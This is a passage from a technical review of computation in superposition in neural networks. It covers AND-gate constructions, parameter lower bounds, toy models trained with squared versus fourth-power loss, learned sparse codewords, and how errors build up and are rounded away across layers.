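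With the stricter condition, the next layer can use the feature. If we feed two such readouts into the naive gate, their errors add up to at most 2ε, so the gate's output is within 2ε of 1 when both features are on and at most 2ε otherwise. The AND therefore meets the same kind of condition, with twice the error. Ten layers could multiply the error by 1,024, so deep networks need a way to correct errors.

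Linear separability doesn't carry over in this way because the gap between on and off can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the activations are two numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and the features are "x is positive" and "y is positive". Both features are linearly separable, but changing x from −0.001 to 0.001 switches the first one on while hardly changing the activations. The output of a ReLU layer can only change at a limited rate, so it can't turn arbitrarily small changes into a jump from about 0 to about 1.

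Hänni and colleagues use this example to argue that no layer can make the AND even linearly separable. That goes too far, because three neurons are enough to compute

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y),

which equals the smaller of x and y and is positive exactly when both are. The gap is still arbitrarily small, though, so the next layer faces the same problem. Continuous features without a minimum active value are in the same situation.

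### How many gates a network can compute

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds on the size of such networks. In their task, the network must compute N particular ANDs in a given order, and a single architecture must handle every possible list of N pairs with only its parameters changed. Different lists therefore need different parameters. A million ANDs can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders, and distinguishing the orders alone takes about 18.5 million bits. In general, the parameters need at least about N log N bits.

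If each parameter holds a constant number of bits, the network needs about N log N parameters. If these parameters also form a constant number of square matrices, it needs about √(N log N) neurons. With one matrix and 8 bits per parameter, a million ANDs would require at least 1,520 neurons. A network of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, although it can store exponentially many.

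The bound holds even if only two features are ever active and the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. It depends more on whether the outputs must be in a particular order. If any order is acceptable and errors are allowed, the proven minimum falls to about N bits, provided the list contains no more than half of all pairs.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the bound, with about √N log N neurons in a constant number of layers. It removes the noise completely by thresholding its intermediate results. Borobia and colleagues contrast this with the approximate linear readouts of Hänni and colleagues, which let a network of width d imitate circuits of width about d^1.5. Thresholding after each stage allows circuits of width nearly d², but this higher capacity depends on a clear gap between 0 and 1.

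| Task | Inputs | Neurons, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of F features, one layer | Separate axes | log⁸F/ε² is enough |
| All pairs of F features, one layer | Superposition | √F/ε² (Theorem 2) or F^(2/3) (abstract) is enough, ignoring logarithms |
| Sparse circuit with F gates per layer | Superposition | F^(2/3)k² is enough, ignoring logarithms |
| Any ordered list of N pairs | Superposition | √N log N is enough, √(N log N) is necessary |

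The first row is consistent with the lower bound in the last row. Computing all pairs is a single task, so the parameters don't have to specify a list of pairs. The readout also records which neurons belong to which pair, and its weights don't count towards the width.

### Gates with inputs other than 0 and 1

The naive gate's output depends only on the sum of its inputs. It outputs 0.2 when both features are at 0.6, but 0.8 when one feature is at 1.8 and the other is off. It also outputs 0.8 when both features are at 0.9, so this neuron's output alone is not enough to distinguish a real AND from a single strong feature.

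In the shared network, a single value from a heavy tail can make hundreds of ANDs falsely appear true and bring the rest close to the threshold. If one of the 1,000 features has value 1.8 and all the others are off, the output is 0.8 for each of the 999 pairs that contain it. At value 10, the output for these pairs is 9, and the other 498,501 pairs average 0.45 because one in twenty of their neurons also receives the strong feature.

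The gate also has no tolerance for noise when one feature is on, because the sum is then exactly at the point where the ReLU starts to respond. We can move this point by changing the bias to −1.5 and doubling the output, which keeps the correct answers for Boolean inputs:

| Inputs | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
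| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.1, 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The new gate ignores noise of up to 0.5 in the sum when one feature is on, but it doubles every error when both are on. In the shared network, it also doubles the average error from a third active feature, from 0.05 to 0.10. The strong single feature still activates the gate. A second ReLU could cap the output at 1 to remove errors when both features are on, but the strong feature's output would then be even harder to distinguish from a real AND.

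The best bias also depends on how many chances there are for each kind of mistake. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies gates that each have their own threshold unit but read features from a shared vector with random directions. The ideal sum is 0, 1 or 2. A threshold above 1.5, the midpoint between 1 and 2, works better than 1.5 itself because far more pairs have one active feature than two. Detecting single features also works better with a higher threshold. When active features are extremely rare, the best threshold reduces the width needed to get every gate right from about 8k log F to 2k log F.

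Another simulation used about a trillion features, with 1,024 active at a time. At one width, a threshold of about 1.6 got every gate right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, while a threshold of 1.5 did so in only 2. These results assume that feature values are exactly 0 or 1. If active values could be as low as 0.7, two active features could sum to only 1.4 even without interference, and both thresholds would miss the AND.

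### Which parts of the proof need Boolean values

Much of the shared construction doesn't depend on the features being Boolean. The random connections and the number of active features alone determine how many neurons read a given pair and how many of those also read a third active feature. The size of the resulting error depends only on the largest value a feature can take.

A neuron that reads a single active feature outputs 0 as long as the feature's value is at most 1. The construction therefore still works when every value is between 0 and 1, but it computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) to within a small error. This function equals 1 only when both features are 1, and it equals 0 when both are 0.5.

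Hänni and colleagues also rely on there being finitely many Boolean inputs with k active features to show that one network can work for all of them. There are infinitely many continuous inputs, but a fine grid of values should be enough to repair this step, because a ReLU layer's output changes only slightly between neighbouring grid points. Adler and Shavit's exact cleaning by threshold cannot be repaired this way if active values can be arbitrarily small. Their lower bound still holds, however, because a network that handles all values from 0 to 1 must also handle 0 and 1.

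Hänni and colleagues and Adler and Shavit both acknowledge that real features may be continuous. Hänni and colleagues add that whether a significant fraction of real features are sparse is an open question, that networks may use some nonlinear features, and that their whole view of computation could be "thoroughly confused". The width of Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of active features. Adler and Shavit also warn that their lower bounds may overstate the difficulty of tasks in which the order of outputs doesn't matter.

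### Random networks and probes

Training may not be necessary to make ANDs readable. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias makes every pairwise AND readable to within ε with high probability. This holds if the number of active features is fixed and the layer's width is about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

The readout for a pair of features adds the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. If one of the features is off, its weight has no effect on the neurons, so the two groups have the same average activation and cancel. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and produce larger positive and negative inputs. The ReLU keeps only the positive inputs, so the first group has a higher average activation.

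This readout handles non-Boolean inputs differently from the sparse construction. If one feature is at 1.8 and the other is at 0, the readout is zero on average, because the cancellation works for any value. When many other features are active, the average readout is roughly proportional to the product x₁x₂, so two features at 0.6 give about 0.36 of the full response.

Heavy tails are still a problem, because the response is also inversely proportional to the length of the input vector. If 20 features are active with value 1, raising one of them to 10 makes the vector about 2.4 times as long. ANDs among the other features then give less than half their usual response, and the noise more than doubles.

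The theorem weakens a common kind of evidence about trained networks. Researchers test whether activations contain a property by fitting a linear readout, called a probe, to them. If a probe can find "French and a contract" in a language model, the model may have learned to compute this AND. But the AND may also be readable just because the model mixes its features randomly enough, even if no later layer uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Sam Marks earlier found that probes can read the XOR of arbitrary features (one or the other, but not both) in language models. They recommend similar caution about features found with sparse autoencoders.

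Probes can still be useful despite the theorem. It shows that a good readout exists, but as Shi and colleagues note about a similar result, this doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on limited data will find it. Researchers could run the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and count only the difference between the two results as evidence. Even then, as with the ring of months, only an intervention could show that the network uses the AND.

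### What training finds

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the universal AND task to see whether it would find the sparse construction. The network had 100 Boolean inputs on separate axes, with exactly three active at a time, and usually 1,000 neurons followed by a trained linear readout. The training loss gave equal total weight to three groups of input pairs, those with neither, one or both features on, because the network might otherwise have failed to learn the rare active outputs.

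The network found a dense solution, in which every neuron reads every input and contributes to every output. Each neuron uses just two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any given pair, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference from other features, they respond as follows:

| Class (weights on x₁ and x₂) | Neither on | Only x₁ on | Only x₂ on | Both on |
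|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 (0.1 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (−0.25 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C (−0.25 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout combines the classes as in the last row and averages over the neurons in each class to reduce interference. A similar pattern emerged when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The two-valued weights improved the loss over the random ones only by a constant factor, and Newgas doesn't expect such clean weights outside toy models.

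Newgas attributes the preference for the dense solution to the number of neurons available for averaging. Each neuron is noisier than in the sparse construction, but all of them contribute to the readout for every pair. Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout is proportional to k²/d for the dense circuit and to k/(√d log²F) for the sparse one, so the dense circuit is less noisy when few features are active and the layer is wide. Weight decay also favours many small weights over a few large ones.

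This experiment is a weak test of the sparse construction itself. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the theorem's formula for the connection probability, log²F/√d, gives 0.67 with natural logarithms, which is hardly sparse. Still, the network spread its computation over all its neurons even when it had enough to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own neuron. With ten or more active features, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as outputs of about 0.4(x₁ + x₂), particularly in layers no wider than the number of inputs.

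Training on other lists of ANDs can lead to other circuits. Adler and Shavit assign most gates in their construction their own random sets of neurons and send both of a gate's inputs to its set. They report that later work with Dan Alistarh found this arrangement in small trained networks. But they recommend it only for inputs that take part in few gates, and in the universal AND task each of the 100 inputs takes part in 99.

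The dense circuit also has an advantage over the naive gate on non-Boolean inputs, which Newgas did not test. With the typical weights in the table, inputs of (1.8, 0) give 0.23 in classes A and B1 and zero in the other two, so the dense circuit outputs exactly 0, while the naive gate outputs 0.8. For inputs of (0.6, 0.6), the dense circuit outputs 0.68 and the naive gate outputs 0.2. These figures leave out the other active features, and a strong one would add noise to the readout of every pair.

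## What networks learn to compute on continuous inputs

The Boolean constructions prove that a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons, but not that training finds such solutions for continuous inputs. Researchers have debated this mostly by studying one small network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, and got a lower error than is possible by computing only 50 of them. Two further studies share an author with this one, Stefan Heimersheim. The first attributed the low error to an unintended feature of the task's design. The second changed how training measures errors and obtained a network that probably does compute all 100 functions.

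### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

The network has 100 inputs, each of which is zero on most examples and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A fixed random matrix first maps the inputs to 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carries them directly to the output, so the 50 ReLU neurons seem to need only to add ReLU(xᵢ).

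The naive solution gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An active input is positive half the time. If the network ignores it, the error is then xᵢ itself, and the average square of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1 is 1/3. If the input is negative, the correct ReLU is zero and ignoring it costs nothing. The mean squared error is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for an ignored function and zero for the others, or 1/12 ≈ 0.0833 on average. (These figures are for one active input, so they don't depend on how often inputs are active.)

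The trained network reached about 0.06 and did not favour any 50 of the inputs. Several neurons contributed to each function. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" instead of computation in superposition because they suspected that it depended less on sparsity than superposition should, though they could not settle whether it did. They were mainly testing a tool that splits a network's weights into simple parts. The tool found a part for each of the 100 functions, though some parts also handled a bit of a second function.

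### An accidental mixing term

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the direct path. The random directions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so each output of the direct path contains its own input plus a little of every other active input. The neurons have to correct this interference as well as supply the ReLU, so their real task is to learn

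y = ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − WᵀW,

where the columns of W are the random directions. M has zeros on its diagonal, and its other entries mix the inputs into one another's targets.

With the task in this form, Bhagat and colleagues could train the 50 neurons with any M they liked:

| Mixing matrix | Result on sparse inputs |
|---|---|
| M = 0 | No better than the naive 0.0833 |
| Random M | Better than 0.0833, with a pattern similar to the original network's |
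| Random symmetric M | Almost exactly the original results |
| Random M of increasing size | Loss falls until the entries have a standard deviation of about 0.03, then rises |
| M present at first, then removed for further training | Loss returns to the naive level at once |

In the last test, the solution did not keep its advantage on clean targets. It should have kept it if the mixing term merely helped training find a good way to compute 100 ReLUs, so the test rules out that more favorable interpretation.

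The extra interference from the mixing term M makes the task easier because 50 neurons can capture only about 50 directions of variation, and M makes some directions matter more than others. With M = 0, all 100 directions matter equally, so half of the target is always left over. With the mixing term, the target for one positive input at a time is (I + M)x, which scales directions by factors ranging from about 0.3 to about 1.5. A network that captures the 50 most stretched directions leaves much less than half of the target behind. With one active input at a time, the lowest achievable loss falls from 0.0833 to about 0.058, close to what the trained network reached. A network that computed 50 ReLUs and ignored the mixing would do worse than it would with M = 0, with a loss of about 0.117.

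The weights fit this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' input and output directions lie mostly in the span of the top 50 singular vectors of I + M, with a sharp drop after the fiftieth. They also built a network without training, by factorising M, and it beat the naive loss for a range of mixing strengths. But it performed worse than the trained network and its weights looked different, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

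### Why squared error does not reward sharing

Without the mixing term, a network trained on squared error learns the naive solution and does not compute all 100 functions. To see why, suppose one neuron must serve two functions, and one of the two inputs is active with a value of 1. If the neuron serves only the first function, the error is 0 when the first input is active and 1 when the second is, so the average squared error is 1/2. If the neuron reads both inputs and sends half its output to each function, both outputs are 0.5 whichever input is active. The active function's output is then 0.5 too low and the inactive one's is 0.5 too high, so the squared errors again add up to 1/2.

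With fourth powers there is no tie. The first option still costs 1/2 on average, but sharing costs only 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125.

The same calculation works for the whole network. Suppose one input is active at value 1, its own output comes out as g, and interference spreads evenly over the other 99 outputs. The floor on overlap applies here too. For 100 features and 50 neurons, it makes the average squared interference at least g²/99. The total error is then at least

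(1 − g)² + g² with squared error, and (1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99 with fourth powers.

Squared error is lowest at g = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, exactly what dropping half the functions costs. With fourth powers, the best g is 0.82 and the total is 0.0056. Other powers can be treated in the same way:

| Power of the error | Best g | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
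| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.0056 | 0.50 |

Sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones. In this task, both give the same total loss under squared error, and the small errors give a lower total loss if the error is raised to any higher power.

If the two options tie, inputs with several active values may explain why training on squared error ends up dropping half the functions. In a shared neuron, a negative value can cancel a positive one before the ReLU, which cannot happen in a neuron that reads only one value.

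### A network that does share its neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct path, and with it the mixing term, and trained the 50 neurons on the fourth power of the error. On average, two of the 100 inputs were active at once. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions, divided by the mean error, was between 0.03 and 0.05 for every power they tried above 2 (from 2.5 to 8), compared with 1.0 for squared error.

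They then worked out most of how the network computes 100 separate ReLUs with 50 neurons. The weights into the neurons fall into two groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each feature has large weights to only five to seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive input activates the neurons of its codeword in proportion to its value. A negative input pushes them below zero, so the ReLU sets their output to zero.

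Two codewords share about half a neuron on average, so most pairs share one neuron or none. If a negative input silences a shared neuron, the positive feature loses roughly a fifth of its signal. In the two-function example above, the feature could lose its entire signal.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a swap test to check that the codewords identify the features. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, they moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons of the other's codeword. In every case, the largest output was then the other feature's. So the choice of neurons determines which feature the output represents, while the strength of their activations encodes the value.

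The output weights do little more than undo the input weights. They have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the linear map that best reverses them. Given the codewords, three numbers are therefore enough to describe the network fairly well: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. How well such simplified networks perform depends on the codewords:

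| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Three numbers, designed codewords of five neurons with little overlap | 1.12 |
| Three numbers, codewords of the trained network | 1.13 |
| Three numbers, random codewords of five neurons | 1.90 |
| 50 functions exact, an emulated offset for the rest | about 26 |
| 50 functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

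The choice of codewords hardly matters, as long as they overlap little. The remaining 13% comes from details that the researchers only partly understand. For example, the weights inside the codewords vary. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two thirds of the variation.

All the outputs are too low, with a single positive input x coming out as about 0.81x for nearly all 100 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, since lowering every output also lowers the false signal in the inactive ones. The calculation above supports their explanation, because it gives a best g of 0.82. It also predicts an 89-fold advantage over the naive solution, while they measured a 28-fold one. This difference is expected because the calculation assumes one active input and perfectly even interference.

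The network's apparent accuracy depends on how error is measured. The comparison of errors across functions counts only the examples on which a function's own input is positive, so it leaves out the false signal in inactive outputs. By the simple calculation, this false signal makes up about 96% of the total squared error. Borobia and colleagues trained the same kind of network with each input active 1% of the time. The mean squared error was 0.00083 after training on squared error and 0.00119 after training on the fourth power of the error. The calculation predicts 0.00083 and 0.00118.

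So by squared error, the network that computes all 100 functions is over 40% worse than one that ignores half of them. I take this as a reason to be careful about using "beats the naive solution" as a test. I don't take it as evidence against shared computation, because the codewords and the swap test show directly that the neurons are shared. But sharing neurons reduces accuracy, and only some losses make that tradeoff worthwhile.

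### Reporting which inputs are active

In *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a similar network on a task that doesn't require accurate values. The input is a sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary, each multiplied by a random positive number. The network has to give equal probability to all the tokens present and none to the rest, whatever their multipliers. The loss was the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

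This network also learned sparse binary codewords. Gibson compares it to a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set by switching on a few bits for each member. To look up an item, a program checks whether all of the item's bits are on. The filter never misses a member, but it occasionally gives a false positive when the set's members have switched on all of a non-member's bits.

The trained network behaves in much the same way. Neurons that belong to the codewords of several active tokens start with higher values, and the hidden layer lowers them so that all the neurons in use have similar values. In rare cases, every neuron in an absent token's codeword also belongs to the codeword of some active token, and the network then gives the absent token nearly the same probability as the active ones. Absent tokens with just one neuron outside the active codewords get a much smaller probability.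 Gibson could not fully explain how the network makes the probabilities so equal.

Because the task is only to identify which tokens are present, errors can fall very quickly as width increases. Suppose 5 features are active and each has a random codeword of 7 out of 100 neurons. About 30% of the neurons are then on, and an inactive feature has all 7 of its neurons on, giving a false positive, about once in 4,000 cases. With 200 neurons and codewords of 14, this happens about once in 17 million. Doubling the width this way squares the false-positive rate, but it only halves the squared interference in a measured value.

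Overlap between active codewords helps a Bloom filter, because fewer neurons are on in total, which makes false positives less likely. The same overlap harms the network that has to output values, because it mixes the values of the features whose codewords overlap.

### The same contrast in wider networks

Borobia and colleagues repeated the comparison of squared and fourth-power losses on 400 small networks, including untrained controls. The networks were 50 to 400 neurons wide, usually with twice as many features as neurons. The researchers trained the networks on continuous inputs but tested their codes on Boolean ones.

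Borobia and colleagues measured cross-talk relative to the floor, as with the released dictionaries. They also calculated a detection limit, the number of active features at which some feature first becomes undetectable. A limit of 4.5 means that detection works for every feature when up to four are active, but fails for at least one when five are active.

| Width | Detection limit: fourth power | Squared error | Untrained | Cross-talk: fourth power | Squared error | Untrained |
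|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.0006 | 18.6 | 1.019 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 1.0003 | 25.0 | 1.010 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 1.0002 | 29.9 | 1.005 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.0001 | 32.3 | 1.003 |

Training on squared error leaves some features with almost no direction of their own, so their readouts are mostly interference. The same problem appears in the networks' own outputs. At width 50, thresholding the outputs of a squared-error network identified a single active feature only 49% of the time, about what we would expect if the network ignores half the features. Thresholding the outputs of the fourth-power networks identified all the active features in at least 95% of trials with up to three active. The difference between the losses persisted with four features per neuron, although the fourth-power networks' detection limit at width 100 fell from 6.0 to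 4.3.

The fourth-power result is less impressive next to the untrained column. Random weights already give low cross-talk, as they did in the comparison with released dictionaries, and they already reach most of the detection limit. Training on fourth powers raised the limit by 42% at width 50 but only 18% at width 400. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the widest ones may have needed more.

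Minimising cross-talk also does not always minimise loss on the task. When Borobia and colleagues fixed random input weights and trained only the output weights, the trained weights produced nearly twice the minimum cross-talk, but their loss was less than a quarter of that from the output weights that minimise cross-talk. The network achieved both low cross-talk and low loss only when they trained both sets of weights together.

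### What carried over from the Boolean theory

The sparse binary codes also appear when the inputs are continuous. The fourth-power network was not given these codes, but it learned to share its neurons in nearly the same way as the sparse construction by Hänni and colleagues. Its codewords are more regular than random ones, which is consistent with the finding that random codewords nearly double the loss.

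Theoretical work proposed these codes for the Boolean AND task, but the network that Newgas trained on that task learned a dense circuit instead. That network had ten times as many neurons as inputs, while the continuous-input network has half as many neurons as inputs, so the difference may not come from the kind of input. On a third task, recognising valid pairs of first and last names, *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* reports that a trained network used the hand-designed mechanism only in part. It is too early to call sparse codewords the general solution.

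Exact outputs did not carry over to continuous inputs. The fourth-power network has to keep the values, so it can't remove interference with a threshold as a Boolean circuit can. A later layer could multiply its outputs by 1.23 to correct the undershoot, but this would amplify the interference by the same factor. Gibson's network comes closer to exact outputs, even though its inputs are continuous, because its task lets it discard their values. How close a network gets to exact outputs seems to depend more on what it has to output than on whether its inputs are continuous.

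The functions are also much simpler than those in the theory, because each ReLU depends on only one input, while an AND combines two. In the main experiment, every input also had its own axis. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the 100 inputs in only 50 dimensions, which put the inputs themselves in superposition, the errors were less even, with a relative spread of 0.20 instead of 0.03. A network ten times larger, with 1,000 inputs in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, had a spread of 0.06. In these two cases they checked only the errors and did not look for codewords.

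None of these networks was given heavy-tailed feature values. With squared error, one feature at ten times its usual strength counts as much as 100 ordinary ones, and with fourth-power error it counts as much as 10,000. A few heavy-tailed features could therefore dominate the training of a network that uses fourth-power error, and the network might then stop treating all features alike.

### Which loss resembles language-model training

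If the choice of loss decides whether a network shares its neurons, we want to know which of the two losses is closer to a language model's. Language models are trained to minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token, not to get individual features right. An error in a feature affects this loss only through the layers that follow.

Near a minimum, any smooth loss is approximately quadratic, so for very small errors it should behave like squared error, though with different weights for different features. But later layers may respond to large errors and ignore small ones, as a ReLU with a negative offset does. This would favour many small errors over a few large ones, as losses with higher powers of the error do.

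Gibson's result is some evidence that a loss of the second kind need not be artificial. Training on the KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant when the target is fixed, produced sparse codewords. However, the target in that task was a set of tokens, which suits such codes particularly well, and Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

The 100 functions were also equally common and equally important, so the choice of which half to drop was arbitrary. A language model's features vary widely in frequency, so it could drop the rarest while barely increasing either loss, and still share neurons among the rest. None of these studies measured how a language model's loss grows with the size of an error in a single feature, which would show which power of the error the loss resembles.

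## How errors build up over layers and whether language models remove them

With AND gates, errors can double at every layer. The trained networks in the previous section had only one layer of neurons, so errors could not build up this way. Language models have dozens of layers and need some way to keep errors from growing, which is much easier with discrete values.

A threshold can push a Boolean feature's reading back to exactly 0 or 1, but it can't do the same for a continuous value. Suppose a network represents an angle, and interference turns 40° into 43°. Since 43° is also a valid angle, a step that moved 43° back to 40° would introduce an error for every input whose true angle is 43°. In general, a step that shrinks all errors in a continuous value also moves different true values closer together.

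A network can still remove some errors from continuous features. If it represents an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1, noise can move the point both off the circle and along it. The network can correct the first error by restoring the radius to 1, but the error in the angle remains. A continuous feature that is usually off has one fixed value, zero, so the network can reset small false signals to that value.

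### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

The idea of restoring values goes back to John von Neumann's work on noisy logic gates in the 1950s. *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae* (Mozeika, Saad and Raymond, 2018) recounts that von Neumann wanted to explain why biological circuits are so robust. He modelled them as logic circuits in which every gate gives the wrong output with a small probability ε. If ε is small enough, such a circuit can compute reliably, and adding gates can make it more reliable even though the new gates are just as noisy.

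Majority voting shows how this works. Suppose each gate errs 1% of the time. A bit that passes through a chain of 100 gates is then wrong about 43% of the time at the end, hardly better than a coin toss. Now let each gate take a majority vote among three independent copies of the bit. If each copy is wrong with probability q, the result is wrong with probability

q′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3q² − 2q³).

Starting from q = 0.05, the error rate falls to 0.017 after one vote and 0.011 after two, then settles at 0.0103. But if ε is above 1/6, the error rate rises towards 1/2 despite the votes.

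Nicholas Pippenger later proved that when each gate's output feeds only one other gate, a noisy circuit needs more layers than a noiseless one to compute reliably. The noisy circuit needs the extra layers because some of its gates only restore values.

The same input produces the same interference every time, so interference is not random in von Neumann's sense. But the noise threshold and the extra depth both reappear in neural networks.

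### A layer that rounds

Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that restores Boolean features in superposition. Let D be the width of the layer and k the number of active features. Each feature connects to a random set of about √(D/k) neurons, with weights of +1 or −1. The layer reads every feature linearly and sends each reading, which includes interference, to that feature's neurons.

If the readings were exact, every neuron would receive a whole number: 0 if none of its features is active, and 1 or −1 if exactly one is. The layer therefore rounds each neuron's input to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. It does this with a staircase function made of eight ReLUs. A single step of the staircase is

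3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3),

which is exactly 0 below 1/3 and exactly 1 above 2/3. Errors of up to 1/3 disappear completely.

The rounding fails if a neuron's combined error is larger than 1/3. In a layer of width 10,000 with 4 active features, each reading is off by about 0.02. If the layer has 20,000 features in total, each neuron reads about 100 of them, and their errors add up to about 0.2. Roughly one neuron in ten would then exceed the limit. The theorem allows up to about D^1.5 features in a layer of width D, ignoring logarithms. At this width that would be a million features, with a combined error of about 1.4, so the guarantee applies to very wide layers. A neuron can also fail if three or more active features share it and push its input outside the range of the staircase, but this is rare when few features are active.

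Readouts still contain some error after a perfect rounding layer. The features' sets of neurons overlap, so reading the features again produces new interference of about √(k/D), up to logarithms, but this error no longer depends on the number of earlier layers. Hänni and colleagues put a rounding layer after every layer of gates. This doubles the network's depth, but lets it imitate sparse circuits whose depth grows as any fixed power of the number of features, with failures on only a negligible fraction of inputs.

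What would the same layers do to a continuous feature? Suppose no other active feature shares its neurons and there is no noise:

| True value | After one rounding layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within three rounds, nearly every value has become 0 or 1. Each round also triples the existing error in any value between 1/3 and 2/3.

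### Whole circuits in superposition

A more general construction uses no rounding layers and allows continuous values. It compresses T small circuits, each a neural network with d neurons per layer, into one network with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits have to share neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input, and the neurons of an inactive circuit should all be at zero.

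The construction copies each neuron of a small circuit onto a set of several neurons in the large network, and a readout averages over the copies. It chooses the sets so that any two share at most one neuron. It also reshuffles them between layers, because errors would build up faster if the same circuits always shared neurons.

An early version of the construction correctly calculated the interference within one layer but miscalculated how it passes from layer to layer. Its placement of the circuits would have made the errors grow out of control in a deep network. The corrected calculation, from 2025, separates three kinds of error.

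*Overlap error* occurs when the correct activations of an active circuit spill into circuits that share its neurons. Its typical size relative to the signal is about √(zd/D).

*Propagation error* comes from errors in the previous layer. An inactive circuit has no activations, but its weights are still in the network. If it receives a false signal, its weights process that signal like any other, and the result adds error to the active circuits. Each contribution is tiny, but there may be thousands of inactive circuits.

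*Switching error* occurs when interference turns on a neuron that should be off, or the reverse. It is negligible while the other errors are small, because small errors can only switch neurons that are close to their thresholds, and those neurons contribute little whether they are on or off.

Propagation error is the largest of the three, but it can't appear before layer 2. The input contains no errors, and a network can be set up so that its first layer reads every circuit cleanly. Layer 1 then has only overlap error, which leaves false signals in the inactive circuits, and layer 2 is the first to process them. A toy model with a single layer of neurons therefore has no propagation error. In preliminary experiments, one-layer networks learned to give each circuit a small set of neurons only when their inputs contained added noise, which imitates the conditions in a later layer.

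The construction withstands propagation error because it assumes that inactive circuits tolerate noise. A small false signal in an inactive circuit must fall on the flat part of the circuit's ReLUs and produce exactly zero. Noise can then reach the next layer only through the few neurons that active circuits are using. Without this assumption, each layer would multiply errors by about √(Td/D).

Take a network of width D = 4,000 with T = 10,000 circuits of width d = 4, of which z = 10 are active. Ignoring constant factors, the typical errors relative to the signal are:

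| Layer | Active circuits | Inactive circuits | If inactive circuits passed noise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 10,000 |

Each layer resets the error in inactive circuits, so it doesn't accumulate. In active circuits, the squared error grows by the same amount with every layer, and nothing in the construction removes it.

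Two active neurons can produce a flat response together, so the flat region need not consist of silent neurons. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) stays at 1 for every x above 1. GPT-2 could therefore have flat regions even though its neurons are active about 20% of the time, far more often than in this construction.

### Computing is much more expensive than storing

For every circuit to work on every input, the number of circuits can be at most about

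T ≈ D²/(z²d²),

up to logarithms. One factor of z is there because more active circuits make more noise. The other comes from the number of possible combinations of active circuits, since the worst error grows with the number of chances for it to occur. In the example, the formula gives 16,000,000/(100 × 16) = 10,000 circuits.

The limit, like Adler and Shavit's lower bound for logic gates, can be understood by counting parameters. T circuits of width d have about Td² weights per layer in total, and the large network has only D².

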